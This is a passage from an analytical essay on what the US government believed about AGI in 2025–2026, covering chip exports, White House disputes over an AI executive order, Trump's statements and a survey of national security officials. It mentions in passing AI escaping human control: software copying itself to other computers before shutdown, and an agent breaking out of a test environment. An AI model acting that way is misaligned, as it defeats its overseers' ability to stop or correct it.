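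The committee is stronger evidence than the USCC's recommendation, because the law requires it and it takes up the time of very senior people. It is also a far smaller step than a Manhattan Project, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A committee needs only some meetings and staff. Legislators would have had good reason to vote for it if they thought AGI had a modest chance of arriving within ten years, or if they only wanted to know what China was doing. The same law authorised about $900 billion of defence spending, and most members may never have read the section on AGI before voting, nor Trump before signing.

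The committee's report to Congress is not due until 31 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the committee could have met every deadline in the law without telling the public anything. Until the report appears, the order mainly shows what a few legislators and their staff thought worth asking. The Pentagon's opinion would be easier to judge from what the committee's leaders do afterwards, such as whether they change budgets or war plans to allow for AGI. A report that only lists possible scenarios would leave the armed forces in roughly the same position as Sullivan left the White House in 2024.

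### Chip exports as evidence of belief

Some observers ignore what officials say and look at which chips they let China buy. In December 2025, ten days before he signed the defence act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The Verge described the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Trump continued to block sales of Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

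One argument is that Trump would not have sold advanced chips to China, America's main rival, for a share of the revenue if he had expected superintelligence within a few years. The reasoning is that superintelligence would give enormous military and economic power to whoever controlled it, and that training it takes huge numbers of these chips. Sullivan, among others, says that chips are China's main constraint.

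The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how often a president who expected superintelligence would approve the same sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a president would approve it one time in ten, and a president who didn't expect superintelligence four times in ten. If we initially thought Trump was as likely to expect superintelligence as not, the sale would lower the chance that he did from 50% to 20%. But if lobbying and trade would lead even a president who expected superintelligence to approve the sale three times in ten, the chance would fall only to 43%.

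There is good evidence for the lobbying. The Verge reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, slowly won Trump over during 2025. Sullivan thought Nvidia wanted the Chinese market partly because Google and Amazon were designing their own chips and might buy fewer from Nvidia. He accused the administration of trading long-term security for short-term commercial gains. Trade diplomacy is another possible explanation. China had threatened to cut off rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump had agreed a trade truce with Xi less than six weeks before the announcement. A president could act for either reason without having thought about superintelligence.

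Sacks had a strategic reason to support chip sales to China. He wanted the world to run on American technology, and a Chinese laboratory that relies on Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei. Someone could hold this view and still expect AGI, reasoning that Washington could cut off the supply later, once China depended on it. Someone who expected AGI very soon might care less about the sale, because chips take time to deliver and install. The first H200s did not ship to China until August 2026, eight months after the announcement.

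The decision is also better evidence of some people's views than of others'. According to The Week's *AI*, Trump was following Sacks's advice when he loosened the chip controls. Sacks had said in August that a rapid take-off to AGI was not happening, and that belief probably influenced his advice. But an analyst should not count his statement and the sale as two independent signs of what the government thought, because both came from the same adviser. Sullivan said that many Republicans in Congress were stunned by the sale, and the AI Action Plan had called for stricter enforcement of chip controls only five months earlier.

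A government's refusal to sell chips is weak evidence that it expects AGI, just as selling them is weak evidence that it doubts AGI. Biden's officials first restricted AI chip sales in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Their written justification concerned China's military, especially weapons of mass destruction. CSIS argues that their larger reason, which they mostly kept to themselves until the 2024 memorandum, was that they considered frontier AI critically important. That may well be right, but frontier AI can be critically important without becoming AGI. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes a general policy of staying several generations ahead in chips and AI, and The Verge traces the controls to the Cold War habit of not selling advanced technology to enemies.

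Buchanan told Klein that chip controls were "a robustly good thing" that the government could do early, meaning that they made sense even though nobody knew exactly how AI would develop. A cautious official may favor a policy because it makes sense under many forecasts, so support for it is weak evidence of which forecast the official believes.

By late 2026 the administration was tightening some controls while continuing the H200 sales. On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Sullivan had raised a similar concern in January, warning that Alibaba and Tencent could build data centres around the world with American chips.

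If the H200 approval proved that Trump's government did not believe in superintelligence, the November rule would be a sign that it had begun to. There had been time for a change of mind, since Trump had adopted the word "superintelligence" in September. The timing of the rule also counts against the idea that he would give up any chip control to please Beijing. But the government had not stopped the direct sales, the obvious step if it had decided that chips would soon determine who controlled superintelligence. The two policies fit together more easily if officials mainly wanted to decide which chips China got and on what terms. Direct sales also earn the Treasury its 25%, while rented computing power in another country does not.

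The administration's treatment of finished AI models is clearer evidence of fear, though again not specifically of AGI. In mid-2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) points out that this undermined Trump's policy of exporting American AI. Officials would hardly have undermined that policy if they had thought the models were ordinary products. But the hacking skills of Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had given them enough reason to fear what AI could already do, whatever they expected of it later.

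## The split in the White House in 2026

For most of its first year, the Trump administration treated fears about advanced AI as exaggerated. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this view as common among officials when Vance spoke in Paris. David Sacks complained of a "doomer industrial complex". In spring 2026, the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to disagree about whether the old policy could continue.

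### How Mythos changed the debate

Some officials knew about Mythos before the public did. A first draft of an executive order on AI security was circulating in February, according to Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, which summarises a Politico article. Over the next few weeks, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Vice President Vance received confidential briefings on what the model could do and what else the AI companies were building.

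In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to the government and to selected companies whose software much of the internet depends on. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

The administration was on bad terms with Anthropic at the time. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that about two months later, White House staff were writing guidance to help agencies get around that designation. Defense One (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and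 hacks foreign computers, was already testing Mythos.

These actions are good evidence that officials believed in the model's abilities, because a government does not usually look for ways around its own blacklist to get an ordinary product. But those abilities were in hacking. Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, which a Treasury Secretary would worry about even if he had never thought about AGI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* credits his concerns with persuading Wiles to help reopen contact with Anthropic.

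By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said publicly that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", which must pass tests before it can be sold. Wiles wrote on X on 6 May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", as Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. Sacks said the real problem was that Chinese and other models would have similar hacking skills within about six months. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

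### The three camps

Politico's article appeared in late May and relied mainly on two senior White House officials and another person close to the administration, none of them named. They described three groups.

Sacks led the group that wanted as little regulation as possible, to keep American companies ahead of China. He had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with him. Wiles and Bessent wanted a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government a first look at new models. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wanted stricter controls. One official, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, called them "AI hawks who are afraid of it". Another official said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was caught in the middle, trying to please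 the industry and protect the government.

The hawks feared that rivals, above all China, would obtain and misuse models like Mythos. In the published accounts, they show no particular fear of people losing control of AI. Hegseth was fighting Anthropic in court over its restrictions on military use, so he wanted tighter limits on who could have the most capable models but looser limits on what his own department could do with them. People who worry about loss of control would generally want tighter limits on military use too.

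None of the three positions depends on a forecast of AGI. Someone who expected AGI within three years could side with Sacks to reach it before China, with Hegseth to keep it from China, or with Bessent because Trump was likely to accept only a voluntary system. Sacks had said in 2025 that a rapid take-off to AGI was not happening, which fits his opposition to new rules, but the reports contain no similar statement from the others.

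The groups were also not clearly divided. One of the officials Politico quoted said Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". A Wired report, *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, describes her as leading the officials, including Bessent and Cairncross, who wanted to revive the executive order after Trump dropped it. Sacks did not object to the voluntary plan until the day of the signing.

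### The order that Trump dropped and then signed

Cairncross's office had been negotiating with the leading AI companies since late April. Its lawyers asked executives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of meetings. On 20 May the executives read a paper copy of the order in the building next to the White House and appeared to accept it. The White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon.

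The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

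Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make the review compulsory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A person familiar with the decision told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

The order was mild and mostly required agencies to protect their own computers. Companies could choose to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release, and under one clause, nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the plan's drawbacks were worth accepting, but they acknowledge that 90 days is a long time in a fast race and that officials might favour some companies when choosing who gets early access.

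Trump also had political reasons to sign something. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter from Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists who wanted the government to test and approve powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release.

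Twelve days after dropping the order, Trump signed it. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change was a shorter government preview, cut from 90 days to 30, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Sacks praised the new version the same day. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he said that it expressly forbade a new licensing regime, though the draft he had helped to stop contained the same clause.

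The visible disagreement between Sacks and the order's supporters came down to 60 days. Those days might matter a great deal to a company trying to release a model before its competitors. But officials with opposite views of AGI could easily have settled on either number, and the episode is better evidence of how Trump makes decisions than of what anyone in the room expected from AI.

### Commerce and the intelligence agencies

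Another dispute concerned who would test the models. On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, which succeeded Biden's AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. The announcement disappeared from CAISI's website a few days later. Sources told CNN that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with the planned order (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

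Cairncross's office had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. National security officials could reply that CAISI's experts might lack the classified information or hacking expertise to judge a model like Mythos. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post).

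The signed order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), favoured the NSA and Treasury over the Commerce Department. In it, Trump gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and put Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Commerce has only a consulting role in the section on frontier models. The order did not give the intelligence agencies their new centre.

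Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gold adds that CAISI could not attend meetings between agencies. It had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year.

The Commerce Department still had a stronger tool than testing, because it administers export controls. In June its head, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter restricting foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, which led the company to take them down for 19 days. Axios described this as effectively a licensing regime. Trump's order had disclaimed compulsory licensing earlier that month, but the disclaimer covered only the part on frontier models. Lutnick's use of export controls therefore didn't break the order's terms, but it went further than the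 order alone would have led people to expect.

This sequence fits Allison's account of government well. Each department proposed doing the work itself and acted with the legal powers it already had. Their positions on testing are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the models were. Commerce officials could have been more worried about AI than anyone at the NSA and still have wanted to keep CAISI.

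### Departures and a secret framework

By late June, several people who had shaped Trump's first AI policies were leaving. Sacks had moved to an advisory council on science and technology, and Sriram Krishnan, who had called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproven, planned to leave by the end of the month. Axios named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the one carrying on their work inside the White House. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also leaving. Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, while Cairncross thought Treasury was interfering.

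Appointments are usually decent evidence because they are public and hard to fake, but here they could mislead. An analyst looking only at job titles in April would have concluded that Sacks no longer had much influence, yet he stopped an executive order in May.

The framework for reviewing models was ready by the beginning of August, and the White House classified it. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) lists some details that three sources gave Axios. The review covers closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt, and many of the best ones are Chinese. A senior executive briefed on the policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

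Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could publish the threshold for review and keep its test methods secret, as it does with export controls on computer hardware.

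That threshold would be useful evidence of what officials fear. Trump's order offers a clue, since it asked only for a benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The testing in Biden's 2024 memorandum was broader and also covered models acting maliciously on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, which includes making systems follow human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. Officials may have added other tests to the classified version, but the public evidence suggests that Trump's administration was checking for fewer of the dangers associated with AGI than Biden's, even though it had seen more capable models.

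Trump did mention control in a related memorandum on 5 June. He told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopted were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The military would want the same qualities in a drone, so the wording does not necessarily show concern about AGI.

The disputes continued in the autumn, though some of the participants changed. At a G20 meeting on innovation in September, the Commerce Department competed for influence with the White House science office under Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Officials were pressing other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI while debating whether to create one themselves, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks opposed the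 idea. In November, Bessent and Lutnick disagreed over chip controls.

### What Trump said about the danger

In September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning that drew enormous attention, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and added that his concern was what would happen if America didn't win. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz place him at the forefront of the unworried.

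Trump gave a reason in another exchange that week, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*: "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." This is a real position on loss of control, that people will always be able to switch a machine off. Coxon's answer was that software can copy itself to other computers before anyone switches it off. Trump's remarks give no sign that he had considered this.

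The President's answer is somewhat better evidence of indifference than a routine reassurance would be, because he gave it when many voters and some of his own supporters were demanding action, and he could have expressed mild concern at almost no risk to himself. But he has a strong incentive to sound calm, and might have said the same thing if he were privately alarmed.

Two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

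He sounded more cautious on 19 November at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which he did not specify, and that people had to manage these carefully. In the same speech, reported in Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his abbreviation for super intelligence).

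The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said on television that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In its account of the meeting, China made a general promise of more cooperation on AI.

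Trump had moved a little between September and November, from no concerns to a few. He was also a guest in China, where Xi had hugged him at the airport, and he gave up nothing by calling for care there. The guardrail on military operations constrains him more, if he keeps to it, but it covers commanders handing decisions to machines, not AI companies losing control of what they build. He said much the same in both months about competing with China and opposing regulation.

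### A change of name

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump first suggested "super intelligence" as one possible new name for AI. He said "artificial" might make people think the technology was not real, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart. A week later he signed an order requiring the use of that name.

Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, also tells the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms where it can avoid them. The newspaper describes the order's purpose as improving the technology's image, at a time when 73% of people in one poll opposed a new data centre in their community.

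Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a program that recommends films. The preamble's praise for AI systems that do "much more than imitate" human intelligence therefore does not express a belief that superintelligence has arrived.

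Counting the word in presidential speeches or government documents therefore measures compliance with the order. An official who expects AI to surpass people and one who thinks it never will must both write "SI", so the likelihood ratio from the earlier calculation is 1 and the word is no evidence of which view the official holds. Even if nobody in Washington had changed their mind, a graph of how often agencies mention superintelligence would jump in October 2026, while mentions of "AI" would fall, wrongly suggesting that the government had lost interest in it.

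Commenting on the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He meant AI in general, including the systems that armies already use. A reader who took the term in its older sense would think he was announcing a treaty-like understanding about machines far more capable than any person. The White House also reported in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term, which someone searching carelessly could mistake for a Chinese endorsement of superintelligence.

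An analyst can still learn from details given alongside the term, such as a date by which systems will outperform scientists or a plan for keeping such systems under control, because these would mean the same under either name. The order could also give the term some meaning later, because Trump asked his science adviser to propose a legal definition and consider whether it should differ from the existing one for AI. Until then, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing "The Era of Super Intelligence" is evidence of branding.

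### Anonymous sources and what can confirm them

Most of what outsiders know about the split comes from anonymous sources. On the record, White House spokespeople repeatedly said that the President's team was working closely together, and one dismissed the reported rift at the G20 as "fake news".

People who leak usually want something. The officials who spoke to Politico seemed to want the dropped order back. They described it as reasonable, voluntary and already agreed with industry, and said that it was "postponed", not cancelled. The person who told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted" presumably opposed it. Industry sources want predictable rules and friendly regulators, and many of them favour CAISI, which is a reason to discount their accounts of its mistreatment somewhat. They also have reasons for secrecy whether or not their accounts are true. Some had signed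 non-disclosure agreements, and the executive who criticised the exemption for open models feared angering officials.

The Daily Beast, Startmag and TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) all retell Politico's article, so a reader who finds the three camps in all of them has still found only the testimony of the few people behind one leak. Retellings can also introduce mistakes. The Next Web wrote that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate and created reporting requirements for companies, but the nearly identical text that Trump signed has neither.

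Leakers can also contradict each other. Politico's source said the order had bypassed the usual consultation with agencies, while Kahn reported that officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating its wording. Both accounts could be accurate if the negotiations were informal, but an analyst studying the departments' views would want to know which departments had seen the text.

The public record supports some of the leaks better than others.

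| What anonymous sources reported | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Trump had postponed the order and might sign it with small changes | He signed an almost identical text on 2 June |
| Sacks talked Trump out of signing | Trump's stated reason matched Sacks's argument, but the call itself rests on unnamed sources |
| National security officials wanted control of testing | The order gave the key decision to the NSA's director |
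| The White House silenced CAISI | The announcement of its new agreements disappeared, but the reason rests on unnamed sources |
| Hegseth thought the voluntary plan too weak | The Pentagon declined to comment, and the order did not become stricter |
| Bessent was among the officials most worried about an intelligence explosion | Treasury got a leading role, but in cybersecurity |

A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director had shown the greatest concern about an unchecked intelligence explosion. The source also said that "most of the administration is accelerationist".

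Bessent's actions partly fit this account. He took charge of much of the response to Mythos, met Anthropic's chief executive, and was expected to lead talks with China. Fear of a hacked banking system would also explain all of that. His public comments in November were about military decisions, chips and Chinese cyberattacks. There is strong evidence that he worried about AI early and acted on it, but only one unnamed person's word that he worried about an intelligence explosion.

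The case for Cairncross's office is weaker. It proposed the evaluation centre and negotiated the order, but in June Bessent's allies complained that Cairncross lacked urgency. At a cybersecurity conference in September, the same week that Trump dismissed the danger of extinction, Cairncross spoke about keeping the technology from adversaries and did not directly address the fear of runaway AI. He may have been worried but careful about what he said in public. Michael Garcia, a policy official at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz on the record that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". If he is right, both leaks and speeches will tend to understate how many officials are concerned.

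Budgets offer little evidence of deep alarm. Agencies have to carry out the June order with money they already have, and the Congressional Research Service noted that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for its clearinghouse in the coming year. This omission proves little, because departments prepare those requests many months ahead. CAISI's size is stronger evidence, because a government that thought its companies might soon lose control of a model would probably want more than 30 people in its main civilian testing unit, or would build up another unit to replace it. The government could be building up such a replacement inside the NSA, whose budget is secret.

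### What "the US position" can mean

On 20 May the American position on frontier models appeared to be a voluntary review of up to 90 days, which officials had drafted and companies had accepted. By the following afternoon there was no such policy. A 30-day version followed on 2 June, and later that month the government forced one company's models off the market. Any claim about what "the United States thinks" in spring 2026 should therefore give a date and name the person or body whose view it is.

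In law, it is fairly clear that the President decides. A White House official told Axios that any policy announcement would "come directly from the President", and Bessent said in November that everyone in the administration was committed to following Trump's instructions. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that American policy depends on whoever spoke to the President last, and that only Congress can make it stable. Foreign governments seem to have drawn a similar lesson. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Beijing saw divisions in the administration behind the latest chip controls and had a reason to stay close to Trump himself.

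Bendor and Hammond's objection to Allison, that presidents are not just one bargainer among many, applies strongly here. Cabinet members spent weeks on a policy, and a man with no full-time government job undid it with a phone call. But the officials got nearly all of it back within two weeks. Someone who read the leaked draft and assumed the departments would try again would have made a better forecast than someone who took Trump's words on 21 May as the American position.

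That may not be typical. Garcia said executives' calls to the President had led to other policies being changed or dropped. If a policy is dropped before anyone leaks it, outsiders have no draft to compare with the outcome.

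## Asking US officials directly

The leaks about the White House came from a handful of people, but a confidential survey can reach more officials and put the same questions to all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank, published such a survey on 2 September 2026. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported for the news site Nextgov that dozens of current and former officials thought there was at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI.

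The headline is accurate. But dozens of people are a tiny part of the US government, so it matters how IST found them and what it asked.

### Who took part

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain how they ran the survey. IST launched the project in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The researchers take sole responsibility for the analysis. Two of them work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions and helped with the questions.

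IST found people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 for completing it. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have felt some pressure to give respectable answers.

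About 97 of the 111 (87%) worked or had worked for the US government. Half of these had at least ten years of service, and they included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior directors from the National Security Council. The others were academics, technologists and people from private companies. IST's 87% combines current and former officials. At the launch event, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that "many" were still serving, but she gave no number (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The split would be useful to know because serving officials can act on their worries and see current intelligence, while former officials may have formed their opinions since leaving, perhaps in a job at a think tank or an AI company.

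Of the respondents with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President, 21% in the intelligence agencies and 17% in or for Congress. Smaller shares had worked in the Energy and Commerce departments and the FBI. The figures add up to more than 100% because a typical respondent had worked in about two of these places. They therefore don't separate the views of the Pentagon from those of the State Department. About two-fifths of all respondents had worked in the Defense Department, since the 47% leaves out people who never worked for the government. DiMolfetta's article overstates this share as nearly half.

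Some 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current jobs. This shared experience matters more than which departments they came from, and few of the Defense Department's roughly three million people have it.

### What they expected

IST defined "AGI-like systems" as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is slightly stricter than requiring human-level performance on nearly all intellectual tasks. Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of these systems was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. The median guess for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never follow. Respondents were evenly split on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI.

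Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% gave 10% or more. Their answers varied widely, with a quarter saying 15% or less and another quarter saying 75% or more.

It's unclear what they were agreeing or disagreeing about. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the question as asking about AI that "operates outside human control". The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) adds "with no way to regain it". An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment for a weekend fits the first description but not the second. Someone with the first description in mind could reasonably answer 90% without being especially alarmed.

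The answers about deaths suggest many respondents did have something short of disaster in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. So most of these officials and experts thought people might well lose control of some AI system, but that humanity would very probably survive it.

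The exact numbers deserve little weight. IST asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. Nineteen people gave years that were out of order, for example a 90% year earlier than their 50% year. Two of them had reversed the list. The other 17 gave answers that made no sense as a set, so IST kept only the middle number from each. People who make this mistake are probably not used to expressing their beliefs as probabilities, so when they answer 33%, they may mean little more than "quite possible".

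### How the results changed in the retelling

IST's own summaries describe its data imprecisely. The press release says "33% expected" AI to escape control within ten years, but 33% was the probability that a typical respondent gave, not the share of respondents who expected it. By coincidence, that share may not be far from 33%. A quarter of respondents said 75% or more and half said 33% or less, so the share who thought loss of control more likely than not must lie between 25% and 50%. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which can't be right if half of them gave it a one-in-three chance or less.

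IST most heavily promoted the claim that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The 61% is about 34 of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, out of 111 respondents. In their foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general describe this as a majority of respondents. Both questions offered ranges, such as 1% to 5%, and nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, so some of them may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit. The other 25 clearly thought the risk was too high, and 22 people clearly thought it was acceptable.

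IST's press release also overstates support for regulation, reporting that 93% favoured "mandatory regulations" on AI in cybersecurity. In the full report, 93% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section wanted some kind of regulatory standard, and 31% preferred separate standards for each industry. None of these slips changes the overall picture, but an analyst who relied on the press release would think the respondents agreed more than they did.

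### How response bias works

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it, which can badly skew the results. In an invented example, a think tank sends a questionnaire to 1,000 officials, of whom 200 are worried about losing control of AI and 800 are not. If 30% of the worried officials reply and 10% of the others do, the think tank gets 60 replies from the first group and 80 from the second. Even if everyone answers honestly and the think tank counts correctly, worried officials make up 43% of those who replied, although they are only 20% of all the officials.

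A larger survey would not fix this. If the think tank wrote to 10,000 similar officials, it would hear from 600 worried ones and 800 others, and would again report 43%. The usual margin of error doesn't help either, because it allows for chance in drawing a random sample but assumes that everyone is equally likely to reply. With 140 replies, the margin is about 8 percentage points, so the think tank would report a range of 35% to 51%, well above the true figure.

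The odds method from the earlier example of a speech and a budget works here too. If the true odds that an official is worried are 1 to 4, and worried officials are three times as likely to reply, the odds among the replies are 3 to 4, or 43%. The method also works backwards on IST's main result. If 87% of respondents gave loss of control a 10% chance or more, the odds are about 6.7 to 1. If such people were three times as likely as others to end up in the sample, their share among all the officials IST might have asked would be 69%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 40%, which is still a large group of worried officials.

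We can also calculate how much the people who didn't reply could change the result. Assuming that all 111 respondents answered the question, about 97 of the 350 people invited gave a chance of 10% or more. The share among everyone invited would be 28% if all those who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, and 96% if they would all have given 10% or more. That range is wide, but even 28% would be more than a fringe.

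No such calculation is possible for the officials IST never invited, who outnumber those it did invite by thousands to one. An organisation that works on AI risk will tend to know people who think about AI risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that they may have over-represented people who see AI as an important policy issue. According to the foreword, the sample size was designed to keep the group from being too biased in either direction, but sample size can't prevent that kind of bias.

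The respondents' answers were good evidence that they were unusual. When asked what the national security community misunderstands about AI, almost all of them said that it underestimates the pace of progress. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI". People who nearly all think their colleagues underestimate AI progress can hardly be typical of those colleagues. Specialists in any field tend to complain that others don't take it seriously enough, so the respondents may have exaggerated the gap, but their answers are the closest thing in the survey to evidence of what ordinary officials think.

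The survey is strong evidence that many experienced people who work on AI and national security expect AGI within about ten years and take loss of control seriously. It also shows how much they disagree. Because the answers were confidential, it probably captures doubts and fears that respondents would leave out of a speech or memo. It can't show what percentage of American officials share these views, and it would be wrong to call them the Pentagon's view.

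### Surveys of other groups

Local officials are easier to survey properly, because there are tens of thousands of them and their contact details are usually public. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. The policymakers worried about surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. But a county commissioner has no say over frontier models and may never have had a reason to form an opinion about AGI.

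Federal auditors can choose whom to question, so they don't have to rely on volunteers. The Government Accountability Office's report *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines how the Defense Department carries out its policy on "responsible AI", meaning AI that is safe, lawful and trustworthy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department. They found that the office overseeing the policy had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

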